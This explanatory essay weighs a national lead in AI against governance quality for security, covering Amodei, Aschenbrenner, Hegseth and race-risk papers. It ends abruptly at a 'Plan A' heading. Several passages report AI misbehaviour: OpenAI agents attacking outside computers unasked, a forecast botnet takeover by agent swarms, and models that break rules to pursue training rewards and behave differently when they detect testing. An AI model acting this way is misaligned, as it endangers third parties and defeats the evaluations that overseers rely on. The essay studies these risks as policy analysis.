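# Technical Lead or Good Governance: Which Matters More for National Security in AI

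## What is being compared: technical lead, governance quality and security

Governments and AI developers disagree about whether a country is better protected by leading its rivals in AI or by building and using AI under good rules and controls. The disagreement intensified over one weekend in September 2026. On Saturday, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which asked the industry to slow the rate at which its models become more capable. By the next day, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had voiced support for a more controlled pace, according to Anews' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026). President Donald Trump responded that Sunday, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins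 AI wins", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026).

Trump conceded that the government could "put guardrails" on AI, and Amodei wants the United States to keep its lead. They disagree about how much weight to give guardrails and the lead. The terms people usually use in this debate (lead, governance, security) each cover several things that don't always occur together.

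### Technical lead

A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far. A technical lead is how far one developer or country is ahead of another in AI capability. Analysts usually measure it in months, as the time a rival needs to release a model that matches the leader's best. If one country releases a model in January and another releases its equal in August, the lead was seven months. Nobody can be certain how long a lead is until the rival catches up, so any figure for today's lead is an estimate.

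Scores on standard tests can make the American lead look smaller than estimates in months do. The *2026 AI Index Report* from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) put the top American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026 and judged the performance gap with China effectively closed. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cited reporting by Fortune magazine that American companies were still months ahead. Both can be right, since a few points at the top of a test may take months to gain.

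A country can lead in compute or adoption as well as in models. Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models, and the United States holds 74% of the world's total, by a White House count that Kumari cites. Adoption gives a very different ranking. In *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), Microsoft uses anonymised software data, adjusted for differences between countries, to estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given quarter. The United Arab Emirates came first in the second quarter of 2026 with 73.3%, as Goron reports in *Ireland rises to third globally for AI adoption* (2026). Despite its lead in models and compute, the United States ranked 21st with 33.0%, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *微软报告* (2026).

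China's position is mixed too. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) reports an earlier round of Microsoft's estimates, in which 15.4% of working-age adults in China used AI, compared with 26.3% in the United States. But China is ahead in scientific publications, patent output and the installation of industrial robots, according to Stanford HAI. It is also ahead in open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that others can run and alter the models on their own machines. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model. According to figures that Kumari gives, Chinese open models made up 41% of downloads last year on Hugging Face, the main public library for such models, a larger share than American ones.

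Military use means how far a country's armed forces have put AI to work in intelligence, planning, cyber operations and weapons. It is the kind of lead closest to national security in the older sense of the term, and the hardest for outsiders to judge, because armed forces keep much of it secret. Microsoft's adoption figures do not measure it. They count a student who tried a chatbot once in the quarter the same as an analyst who used one all day, and they do not cover what a defence ministry has bought or learned to operate. A country's army may not have worked out how to use AI even if a private company there has the best model in the world.

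The September dispute centered on the lead in models, which is hard to hold because rivals can copy. Fast-following means staying close behind a leader by using its outputs, its published methods, techniques it has shown to work or secrets stolen from it. One cheap method is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one and gains many of its abilities without paying for the original research, though stealing the weights is even quicker.

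Governments try to slow the countries behind them in AI with export controls, which ban or require licences for selling certain goods abroad, in this case advanced chips and the machines that make them. Amodei wants the United States and its allies to restrict both, stop smuggling and remote access to data centres, and tighten security at AI companies. Kumari reports that he believes these steps together could widen the American lead over the next three to five years. The Trump administration argues for the lead, but Trump reversed decisions that would have limited sales of advanced chips to China. Emily Feng, White House correspondent for the American public broadcaster NPR, pointed this out in Kelly and Feng's *With AI, what's more important for the U.S. — winning or safety?* and called it a big tension in American AI policy.

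### Governance quality

Governance quality is how well the rules, controls, oversight and incentives around AI development and use limit its risks in practice. A country's companies can govern AI well while its ministries govern it badly, or the reverse, so it makes sense to assess developers, the state and the armed forces separately.

Within a developer, governance covers how staff train and test a model, who can access the weights, and whether managers will hold back a model that looks unsafe. Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy that lists which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Publishing a policy doesn't guarantee that a developer will follow it, so Amodei asks every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators. These outside assessors would have employee-like access to the company's systems and training process, and could see whether it keeps its commitments and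 report incidents. He takes the idea from banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees.

The state adds law, the agencies that test and enforce, and the means of finding out when something has gone wrong. People disagree about how much of this work only a state can do. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that asks the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Their reason was that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. David Sacks, co-chairman of a White House advisory council on science and technology, thinks the companies need no such help. According to the Associated Press, he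 wrote to their leaders that the easiest way not to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) "is for you to agree not to build it". If Sacks is right, good governance inside a handful of companies might be enough. But Amodei had already argued that some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult and need government support.

In the armed forces, governance quality means sound decisions about which tasks an AI system may carry out without a human decision, how thoroughly engineers test it before troops rely on it, and who is accountable for its errors. Civilian rules may not cover these decisions, since a state can exempt its military. A force that deploys AI quickly but tests it poorly has both a lead in military use and a governance problem.

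Good governance is not the same as having a lot of regulation. China is the usual example. According to Feng, its government has put very strict controls on the development and public use of AI, mostly to protect itself politically, and many of the strictest rules concern what content the public may see. A censorship rule can be severe and well enforced without making a model's weights any harder to steal. Feng also concludes that regulation need not slow development, because Chinese companies have almost caught up with American ones under these rules. China's experience supports this, but it is only one country, and rules about what a chatbot may tell the public probably slow a developer much less than limits on training would. Strong governance can also exist where there is little law. Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators before any statute required it, though a company can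 withdraw a voluntary commitment.

Democratic government does not guarantee good governance of AI either. The Associated Press notes that American lawmakers agree more guardrails are needed, but that even narrow attempts at rules have failed over the years. An authoritarian state could in principle guard its model weights closely and test its military systems carefully. People confuse democratic government with good governance of AI because many of them, including Amodei, fear powerful AI in authoritarian hands. That fear is about which country holds the power, so it bears on the technical lead rather than the quality of governance.

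Governance quality can also fall without any change in the rules, as models become more capable. By Amodei's account, the models of 2023 were too weak to pursue tasks coherently on their own, and could not deceive people or attack computers to any serious degree. Controls that were adequate for those models may be inadequate for systems that can break into computers. A governance score is therefore of little use unless it is considered alongside the capability of the systems being governed.

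It is also circular to call governance good because no disaster has happened and then cite the absence of disaster as proof that good governance works. A fair test needs evidence about governance that does not depend on the outcome, such as whether outsiders tested a model before release or whether a company followed its own policy. Measures that involve both governance and the lead need the same caution. Export controls, for example, are government rules that act on the lead, and guarding model weights is a form of governance that partly preserves it.

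### National AI security and its four threats

National AI security is a country's protection against harm from AI. The harm can come from rival states, theft of models, misuse by criminals or terrorists, and accidents or loss of control in the country's own systems. A technical lead helps more against some of these threats than others.

A technical lead could count for a great deal against a rival state that uses AI to attack or coerce, because the outcome depends on whose tools are better. For example, a defender whose model is first to find the flaws in the defender's software can repair them before an attacker exploits them. Advocates of a slower pace accept this, including Amodei, who argues, as Kumari reports, that if American companies slowed by more than their lead, Chinese projects could move ahead and create a significant national security risk. The benefit of a lead still depends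 on the state using what its companies have built.

Theft partly reverses the relation between technical lead and security, because better models give rivals more to steal. A lead does not by itself protect model weights, and a rival that copies them closes the gap at once.

Misuse includes a criminal group running cyberattacks or a terrorist seeking help with a biological weapon. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether a model will serve these purposes depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. A lead helps indirectly. If only the leader's models have a dangerous ability, and the leader guards them, everyone has some months to prepare before other developers reach the same level. An open-weight model with that ability may then appear, possibly from another country. Users who hold the weights can try to strip out the safeguards, and the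 developer cannot recall the copies.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or reverse. A lead over a rival has little bearing on this danger, because the danger comes from the country's own AI systems and the leader is the first to encounter the new behaviour of more capable models. In the summer of 2026, agents built by OpenAI, a company at the frontier, attacked outside computers without being asked to. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, as badly behaved as that one, could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is one executive's forecast and is not based on measurement, but the argument does not depend on his timing, because a lead over China would not have stopped OpenAI's agents.

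A technical lead still offers some protection, though weak, against the risks of AI. According to the Associated Press, Trump holds that winning the race would itself help to deal with them, and it might do so in at least two ways. A country that is well ahead has more time for safety work. Well-built AI systems are also likely to be among the best tools for defending against badly built ones, a view Amodei shares. A country's own governance is limited too, because it reaches only the developers under its authority, and a botnet that escaped from a careless laboratory abroad could still cross the border. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over his fears about AI, concluded that the United States and China should slow down together. He told the Associated Press that running the same race with China could be equally dangerous.

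Some serious worries fall outside these four threats. Amodei lists economic disruption among the risks of AI, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman has warned of one person or company holding too much power. Either could weaken a country, but they raise questions about welfare and constitutional order that a comparison of technical lead and governance for national security would obscure.

Much of the disagreement comes from which disaster on this list people think is most likely. Even if they agree on how each factor works, someone who most expects a Chinese attack will put more weight on the lead, and someone who most expects a runaway AI system at home will put more on governance.

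### Three senses of "matters more"

People who agree about the threats can still talk past each other, because "matters more" has at least three meanings:

- **Greater effect of a small improvement.** The question is whether a little more lead or a little better governance would add more security from where a country stands now. It is the meaning a government needs when it decides where to put its next billion dollars. The comparison has to run through cost, because a month of lead and a step up in governance share no natural unit.
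- **Greater share of past outcomes explained.** A historian asks why some countries or companies came to harm and others did not, and which factor accounts for more of the difference. The answer depends on how much each factor varied. If every country had equally good governance, governance could explain none of the differences, however much good it did.
- **The factor without which the other is useless.** Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a claim of this sort for the lead when he remarked of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter", a line that The New Indian Express quotes in *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. The mirror image is the claim that a lead is worthless to a country that cannot control what it has built.

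An example with invented numbers shows how the answers can diverge. Suppose a country is *L* months ahead, and the chance that nobody steals its model weights is *q*. Suppose also that a theft wipes out the whole lead. The lead it can expect to keep is then

*E* = *L* × *q*.

Let the lead *L* be 12 months and *q* be 0.9, so that *E* is 10.8 months. For the same money, the government can buy one more month of lead or improve security enough to raise *q* to 0.95. The extra month adds 0.9 months to *E* and the better security adds 0.6, so at the margin the lead matters more.

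Suppose that over the previous decade the lead stayed between 11 and 13 months, while security varied between a *q* of 0.3 and a *q* of 0.9. The changes in the lead would shift *E* by only 1.2 months with *q* at its midpoint of 0.6, while the changes in security would shift it by 7.2 months with *L* at 12. Security, which is a part of governance, therefore explains most of the variation in *E*. Under the last meaning, the two factors tie, because *E* is zero if either *L* or *q* is zero, so the three meanings give different but correct answers for the same country.

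Whether the next investment should go to lead or security also depends on the starting point. If *q* had been 0.3, the extra month would have added 0.3 and the better security still 0.6, so the government should have spent the money on security. The formula also leaves out accidents and misuse. Including them gives governance some value even for a country with no lead, which tips the tie in its favour. Placing a higher value on deterring rivals would strengthen the case for another month of lead.

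One view is that a technical lead determines national security, because the country with the most capable AI will be able to defend itself and set the terms for everyone else. A second is that governance determines it, because the gravest harms come from systems that their owners fail to secure or control, whoever is ahead. A third, held by Amodei, is that a lead is valuable mainly because it gives developers and governments time to work on safety, and that it protects a country only if they use that time well.

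## The view that the lead decides security

The argument for putting the lead first has four steps. Advanced AI will decide which countries are militarily and economically strong. Whoever gets ahead early will pull further ahead, because AI speeds up AI research. A hostile country with the lead could then set terms that no domestic safety rule would undo. Losing the lead is therefore worse than the accidents that rushing may cause. Politicians who hold this view usually assert one or two of these steps. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an early full statement of the argument in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his long essay *Situational Awareness*.

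### Why a lead in AI might be decisive

A country that falls behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles can compensate with strength elsewhere. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would be different, because it would supply billions of automated scientists and engineers who could improve every kind of weapon at once. His analogy is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had a technological lead he estimates at 20 to 30 years. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and had 292 dead, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead.

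Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could give as large an advantage as the US-led coalition had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. He thinks such a lead could even defeat a nuclear deterrent, by using better sensors to find submarines, tiny drones to sabotage launchers, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile.

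American politicians of both parties make the same claim. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer warned that a country behind China on AI would fall behind "everywhere", a remark quoted in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), two law professors' critique of the idea of an AI race. Treasury Secretary Bessent said on 8 September 2026 that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", and indicated that the defence budget would not protect the country, according to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. On 4 December Trump called the microchip the most powerful weapon in the world, if a short item in the Russian tabloid Life.ru, *Трамп заявил о превосходстве США над Китаем в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2026), reports him accurately.

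The second step, that a lead compounds, does more work than it first appears to. Suppose the leader is *L* calendar years ahead, and AI-driven research packs *r* ordinary years of progress into each calendar year. The leader's advantage, in ordinary years of progress, is then

*G* = *r* × *L*.

A century in a decade means that *r* is 10, so a two-year lead gives a *G* of 20 years, about the lower end of the gap Aschenbrenner sees in the Gulf War. But in April 2026 Bessent himself put the American lead at only three to six months, as Curtis reported in *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*. At the same speed, that lead is worth 2.5 to 5 years. For the Gulf War comparison to hold with so short a lead, *r* would have to be between 40 and 80. Aschenbrenner does allow for a speedup like this. He thinks a lead of months could be decisive if AI systems that do AI research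 set off a fast enough "intelligence explosion", since those months might separate roughly human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones.

The third step concerns what a rival would do with such an advantage. Aschenbrenner worries about a dictatorship that never ends. Robotic police and soldiers programmed to obey one leader would remove the threat of coups and revolts, and the same power would let that leader impose his will abroad. Arbel and Tokson quote Vice President JD Vance speaking of Americans "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control. Senator Jim Banks told a Breitbart News event in March that if the Chinese win the race "they'll seize the moment and dominate us", according to his office's *Exclusive* (2026).

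A more modest version of this step may be more persuasive. In an article that the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) put on its website, Representative Brian Mast argues that even a six-day head start in finding and fixing software vulnerabilities matters. This argument does not require superintelligence or world conquest. But it supports a much weaker conclusion, since a government could get the same six days by having developers show a model to defenders before they release it.

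### Hegseth and the Pentagon's strategy

The best-known statement of the last step comes from Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. He wrote in the department's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how far an AI system does what its operators intend. He was referring to how quickly the armed forces adopt models that companies have already built, though out of context the line could be read as a claim about building ever more powerful AI.

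The strategy is one of three memoranda the department issued on 9 January 2026, three days before Hegseth gave a speech on the same agenda, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth orders his staff to track how fast units deploy AI. He wants the military to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. His list of "blockers" to remove includes test and evaluation, certification and the authorisations a system needs before it may operate on military networks. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not in statute. Contracts must let the department put a model to "any lawful use".

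This fills a gap in the argument. The coalition in 1991 was ahead in weapons it had already built and trained with, and a force that took three years to approve each model would waste most of its country's advantage. But Hegseth offers no evidence for his comparison of the two risks. The metrics he orders cover speed, usage, mission impact and "model objectivity". None is specifically about reliability, so the department could learn that it is moving faster without learning whether the added speed was worth the risk.

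The comparison has a simple structure. Haste is worth it if

*a* × *A* > *b* × *B*,

where *a* is how much haste lowers the chance of losing the lead, *A* is the harm from losing it, *b* is how much haste raises the chance of a serious accident, and *B* is the harm from that accident. Bessent and Vance talk almost entirely about *A*. Trump's remarks on 13 September were about the other side: he said that "a lot of negative forces" were exaggerating risks that might never materialise, as Yeni Şafak reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*. People inside the companies disagree with him about that. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that month that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, in a post quoted by the conservative site RedState in *Trump* (2026). If *A* and *B* are both catastrophes on this scale,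 saying how terrible a Chinese victory would be does not settle anything. The answer depends on *a* and *b*, and those who put the lead first have said very little about either.

### What its holders accept about governance

Almost everyone who holds this view wants some controls. Aschenbrenner was stricter about guarding secrets than most advocates of regulation. He thought in 2024 that American laboratories were so poorly protected that China could infiltrate them with trivial effort, and that key breakthroughs would leak within 12 to 24 months. He wrote that this failure would be the national security establishment's "single greatest regret before the decade is out", a line quoted in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). He also praised export controls on chips and wanted the big computing clusters built in the United States rather than in dictatorships. He wanted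 the leader to be able to use part of its lead for safety, perhaps by delaying six months at a critical point, which brings him close to Amodei's position. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the Marine Corps University, similarly argues that the "Free World" must win the race and also avert existential risks that remain whoever wins.

Aschenbrenner rejects a safety treaty while the race is close, because either side could break out of it with a crash programme, and the temptation would be too great if months were decisive. He would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. Bessent made a related point about the Beijing summit in May 2026, when he said that China was interested in discussing guardrails because of the American lead, according to Lawder (2026) in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

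Trump's concessions are less clear. He postponed one executive order on AI because he did not want anything to "get in the way of that lead", then less than two weeks later signed a similar one that asks companies to voluntarily share advanced models with the government before release, according to the article on Banks's website. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a strong and smart (high IQ!) president", and that Washington already has "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over the companies, as Anews reported in *Trump says US has vast regulatory power over AI firms* (2026). RedState takes this as a reference to June, when his administration blocked foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models on national security grounds. So Trump does believe in controlling AI companies, but he wants to do it case by case, at the president's discretion, rather than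 through standing rules.

The administration made more commitments in the autumn but kept the same priority. At the end of September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord that he called morally binding, in which the companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. At a White House meeting in December, they promised to have the auditors in place by the end of the year and said they wanted an independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). A new Super Intelligence Force is responsible for the government's side of the work, and its stated task is to keep America in front.

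Dealings with China followed a similar course. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the Shenzhen summit later that month, Trump said that he and Xi Jinping would "do some joint guardrails" but gave no details, and added, "Whoever wins, that side wins." WFTV's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says* also quotes Ilaria Mazzocco of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who doubts that either side has much incentive to restrict itself when it doesn't trust the other to do the same. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Bessent told CNBC the leaders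 had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, though no written statement included this.

Nearly all of these measures are voluntary, unwritten or dependent on the president. That broadly fits the view, since people who hold it accept governance that protects the lead or doesn't reduce it, but resist governance that might slow American developers.

### Whether the advantage would last

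Arbel and Tokson dispute the second and third steps. They think an American lead is worth having but will not last, because knowledge about AI spreads. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of its "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but competitors could see from the release that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek had a reasoning model of its own.

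This example is a problem for Aschenbrenner's proposal to prevent leaks by locking down the laboratories. Tighter security would not have helped with o1, because what leaked was the fact that it had succeeded. Such security would also do little to stop distillation through a public service. Anthropic has documented more than 16 million exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributes to three Chinese companies. To stop this kind of copying, a developer would have to monitor its customers far more closely, or keep its best models off the market and lose revenue that pays for the next model.

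Some leads do hold. Arbel and Tokson point to stealth aircraft and to the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, where leaders have stayed ahead for decades because of their factories, capital and manufacturing know-how that is hard to write down. Aschenbrenner thinks AI algorithms are different, since the essential recipe could be passed on in a one-hour call. Both sides agree that this knowledge spreads easily, but they disagree about whether the leader can gain a decisive advantage before it spreads.

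Self-improving AI is the best reason to think it could. Arbel and Tokson reply that technologies usually meet diminishing returns, that hardware and electricity will become the bottlenecks, and that a follower will catch up once its own systems start to improve themselves. In the formula above, *G* is large only while *r* is large. If research speeds up tenfold and later returns to its ordinary pace, a follower six months behind is five years behind at the peak and six months behind again afterwards. Nobody in this exchange has measured *r*, and there could still be a dangerous period in the middle. If the objection is right, a leader who wanted permanent security would have to do something drastic during that period. Arbel and Tokson list the options as conquering the rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or credibly threatening it with annihilation.

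Aschenbrenner's critics also doubt that AI could cancel a nuclear deterrent, because many of China's nuclear systems are not networked and so are hard to disrupt by hacking. This only partly answers him, since his scenario also relies on sensors, drones and interceptors. But someone has to manufacture that equipment, and he concedes that China builds faster, having added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. China might therefore be ahead in turning models into hardware even if its models were slightly behind. He also shares his critics' fear that a country about to lose its deterrent might attack first, so a growing lead could cause the war it was supposed to prevent.

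Another difficulty is that Bessent said the United States cannot pause because China won't, but said at the same event that China will not overtake America because its companies only copy American advances, according to Panamericana's *EE.UU. alerta que China podría cambiar el equilibrio mundial*. If that is right, an American slowdown would leave China with less to copy. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace compares the United States to a speedboat and China to the water skier behind it, who slows when the boat does, as reported in The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026). Bessent could answer that China, having nearly caught up, may now be able to advance without American work to copy. That is possible, and the o1 case offers some support for it, because Arbel and Tokson think it moved the competition to an area where Chinese laboratories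 could innovate. The faster China could advance without American work to copy, the larger *a* becomes and the stronger the case for haste.

### Whether companies invented the race

Another criticism is that the race is a sales pitch. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer, traces how technology companies have used China to argue against regulation since at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on facial recognition would let Chinese firms get ahead. Defence suppliers used the same argument to win a larger military role for AI. Scale AI had won a $249 million Pentagon deal, and in January 2025 its then head, Alexandr Wang, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "must win the AI war". Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after his essay appeared, and it now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion,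 much of it in energy, chip and data centre companies that would profit from a national build-out.

None of this shows that the argument is wrong, and Transformer itself acknowledges that some advocates sincerely believe what they say. But when advocates have a financial motive, claims that outsiders can't check, such as a contractor's estimate of Chinese military spending on AI, should count for less until someone without a stake confirms them.

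The charge also explains less than it once did. By September 2026 the heads of several leading companies were asking for a more controlled pace, while the president insisted on the race. Wang, now chief AI officer at Meta, published an essay in November warning that humanity could lose control of superintelligence, according to VOA. Politicians also use the argument for their own purposes. The Straits Times suggests that Bessent's September remarks were aimed at Americans who object to data centres near their homes.

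### What China wants

If China isn't trying to build superintelligence, the third step is much less urgent. The public evidence on its aims is mixed. In 2017 the Chinese government set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, which is ambitious but doesn't specifically include superintelligence. The country introduced its first major AI regulations in 2021, and in September 2026 its ambassador to the United Nations called for a global framework of "institutional guardrails", according to the essay in The Conversation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries.

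Speeches are weak evidence of a country's aims in AI. A country that is behind has good reason to ask for rules that would restrain the leader. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Beijing think tank, said that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", as NDTV Profit reported in *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. A country seeking either parity or the lead could say this, and Gao does not speak for the government.

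Aschenbrenner says he does not know the intentions of the Chinese Communist Party, but he argues that intentions can change faster than capability. Google looked far behind when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but it was competing hard a year and a half after it began to take the contest seriously. China has the engineers and the power supply to do the same once its leaders decide that superintelligence matters. A rival that waited for proof of that decision would have wasted the time it spent waiting.

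This seems a good reason to start preparing before anyone is sure of Beijing's plans, because chip factories and secure data centres take years to build. It is a poorer reason to cut safety testing now, because if China has not yet begun a serious effort, the United States has more time than the race story implies. American behaviour may also influence China's decision, since a government that announces a race for dominance gives Chinese leaders a reason to join one. Arbel and Tokson describe a security dilemma, in which each side's defensive investment looks aggressive to the other and prompts a response.

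### Selling chips to the rival

The tension that Emily Feng saw in American chip policy is greatest for those who put the lead first. The essay in The Conversation estimates that China has perhaps a tenth of the computing power of the United States, and Sheehan thinks this shortage is why Chinese companies depend on distillation. The United States still bans the sale of its most advanced chips to China, but VOA notes that it licenses some others, including Nvidia's H200 processors. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of the 2024 forecasts, Dubach lists looser export controls as one way events have departed from the security response Aschenbrenner expected.

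The sales can be defended on the grounds that the chips are not the newest and that a Chinese industry running on American hardware has less reason to perfect its own. These are reasonable points about an ordinary strategic technology, where a government weighs some loss of advantage against revenue and influence. They are much harder to accept from an administration whose Treasury secretary says that nothing else would matter if China pulled away. The same administration rejects safety rules because they might reduce the lead. If it can accept that risk for chip exports, it needs a further reason for refusing to accept it for safety.

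## The view that governance decides security

Those who put governance first make two arguments, which rest on different evidence. They argue that with today's AI, a country that leads in AI but has weak controls builds tools that its enemies, criminals and its own malfunctioning agents then use against it. On superintelligence, they argue that any progress fast enough to make a lead decisive would also make loss of control most likely, so winning would bring no security.

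### Harm from the leader's own technology

Poor security lets rivals steal what the leader builds. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a Gladstone AI report, concluded that the United States would have to close severe security gaps for any advantage in AI to last. The weak points it examined include hardware supply chains, the power supply to data centres, staff, and control of the AI systems themselves.

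Locking down the laboratories, as Aschenbrenner proposed, would help against theft but not against harms that don't involve theft. A criminal can use a model through an ordinary customer account, and agents like OpenAI's in the summer of 2026 start out inside their developer's network.

Such failures may become harder to catch. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI systems already knowingly break rules to pursue the rewards used to train them. They add that frontier models can often tell when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently when they can. Rule-breaking is a reason to want better governance, but models that behave well only when tested also weaken governance, because testing before release is one of its main tools.

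The argument from present harms is easier to accept because it does not depend on a forecast about superintelligence. However, it shows only that poor controls do more harm as models become more capable, not that a country should give up its lead to get better controls. Better domestic rules also do not help against foreign models, because the rules do not apply to them.

### Why a decisive lead would also be the most dangerous

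Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, set out the superintelligence argument by taking the assumptions behind a race as given and working out what follows. The assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage over every state without it, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. A government that doubted either would have no reason to race.

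Superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage only if it brought a sudden leap in military power, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or intervene to stop it. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since no state could dominate a country that can still retaliate. Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers from these premises, and a state would have to survive all three to win.

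The danger of war would begin before anyone had built superintelligence. If China believed that an American project was about to neutralise its deterrent, it would have a reason to strike the data centres and chip factories first. It might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, in the hope of keeping the war limited. In one war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, countries that were behind regularly went to war. Tight security might not help, because if China couldn't keep pace by stealing from the project, it would have more reason to attack. Gathering the staff and chips in one place to keep spies out would also give an attacker a single target.

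Katzke and Futerman see only three ways around this. China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no rival to race. The project might stay hidden, but its buildings, electricity use and recruitment would reveal it. Or China might choose not to attack because it expected to win, but that would require a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

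If the project survived, its owner would have a system able to overwhelm the world's strongest armed forces, and losing control of it would threaten the owner's existence. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is overall. They argue that it is more likely if, as the racer assumes, the system would give its owner an advantage over every rival's army and AI, because that implies extremely fast progress, perhaps driven by AI systems that improve AI. Methods that controlled one generation of systems might fail on the next, and developers would have little time to find new ones. Competition would also draw people and money away from safety research.

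For a six-month lead to match the Gulf War gap, research would have to move at 40 times its usual pace. At that pace, a safety team that spent one week investigating a warning sign would fall behind by about nine months of ordinary progress.

The last danger remains even if the system obeys its owner. The company, project leader or part of the security services that commanded it would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China, and could carry out a coup far more easily. Democracy would then depend on the goodwill of a few people. Katzke and Futerman think a race makes this worse because the project has to move quickly and in secret. They direct this argument at people who want to beat China in order to defend democracy.

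The paper assigns no probabilities to these dangers. If a state had an independent 80% chance of surviving each of the three, for example, it would have only about a 51% chance of surviving them all (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

The argument's weakest claim is that a decisive lead has to come from fast progress. A leader might instead pull ahead slowly until nobody could catch up. Katzke and Futerman think this unlikely, because rivals would see it coming and attack or steal the technology, and because gradual advances spread across borders. But fear of nuclear retaliation might well deter an attack. A leader that could prevent copying would then still have a slower and safer route to dominance, though American companies have so far struggled to prevent it.

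Katzke and Futerman say that the United States could keep a broad technological advantage over China without racing to superintelligence, so their paper does not argue against being ahead in general.

### How a race could cause a war nobody planned

Rendall and colleagues consider a different set of risks: losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI. They mention the danger of an American dictator only in passing. They are also less sure that a rival would attack first. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. Clear signs of an intelligence explosion could change this, and a race would make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, where a large share of advanced chips is made.

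The paper goes further than *The Manhattan Trap* by describing routes to war that require no decision to stop a rival's project. Inspectors cannot count AI capability as they count missiles, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. A weaker state might hand nuclear launch decisions to a machine, a step with a precedent in the Soviet "dead hand" system. Governments that feared a first strike might be quick to fire, even if the fear was unfounded.

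This version can survive an objection that would defeat the other. According to Rendall and colleagues, James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence. If he is right, superintelligence would not be decisive, and Katzke and Futerman's reason for a pre-emptive attack largely disappears. The risk of miscalculation would remain, because governments act on what they fear.

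### Plan A

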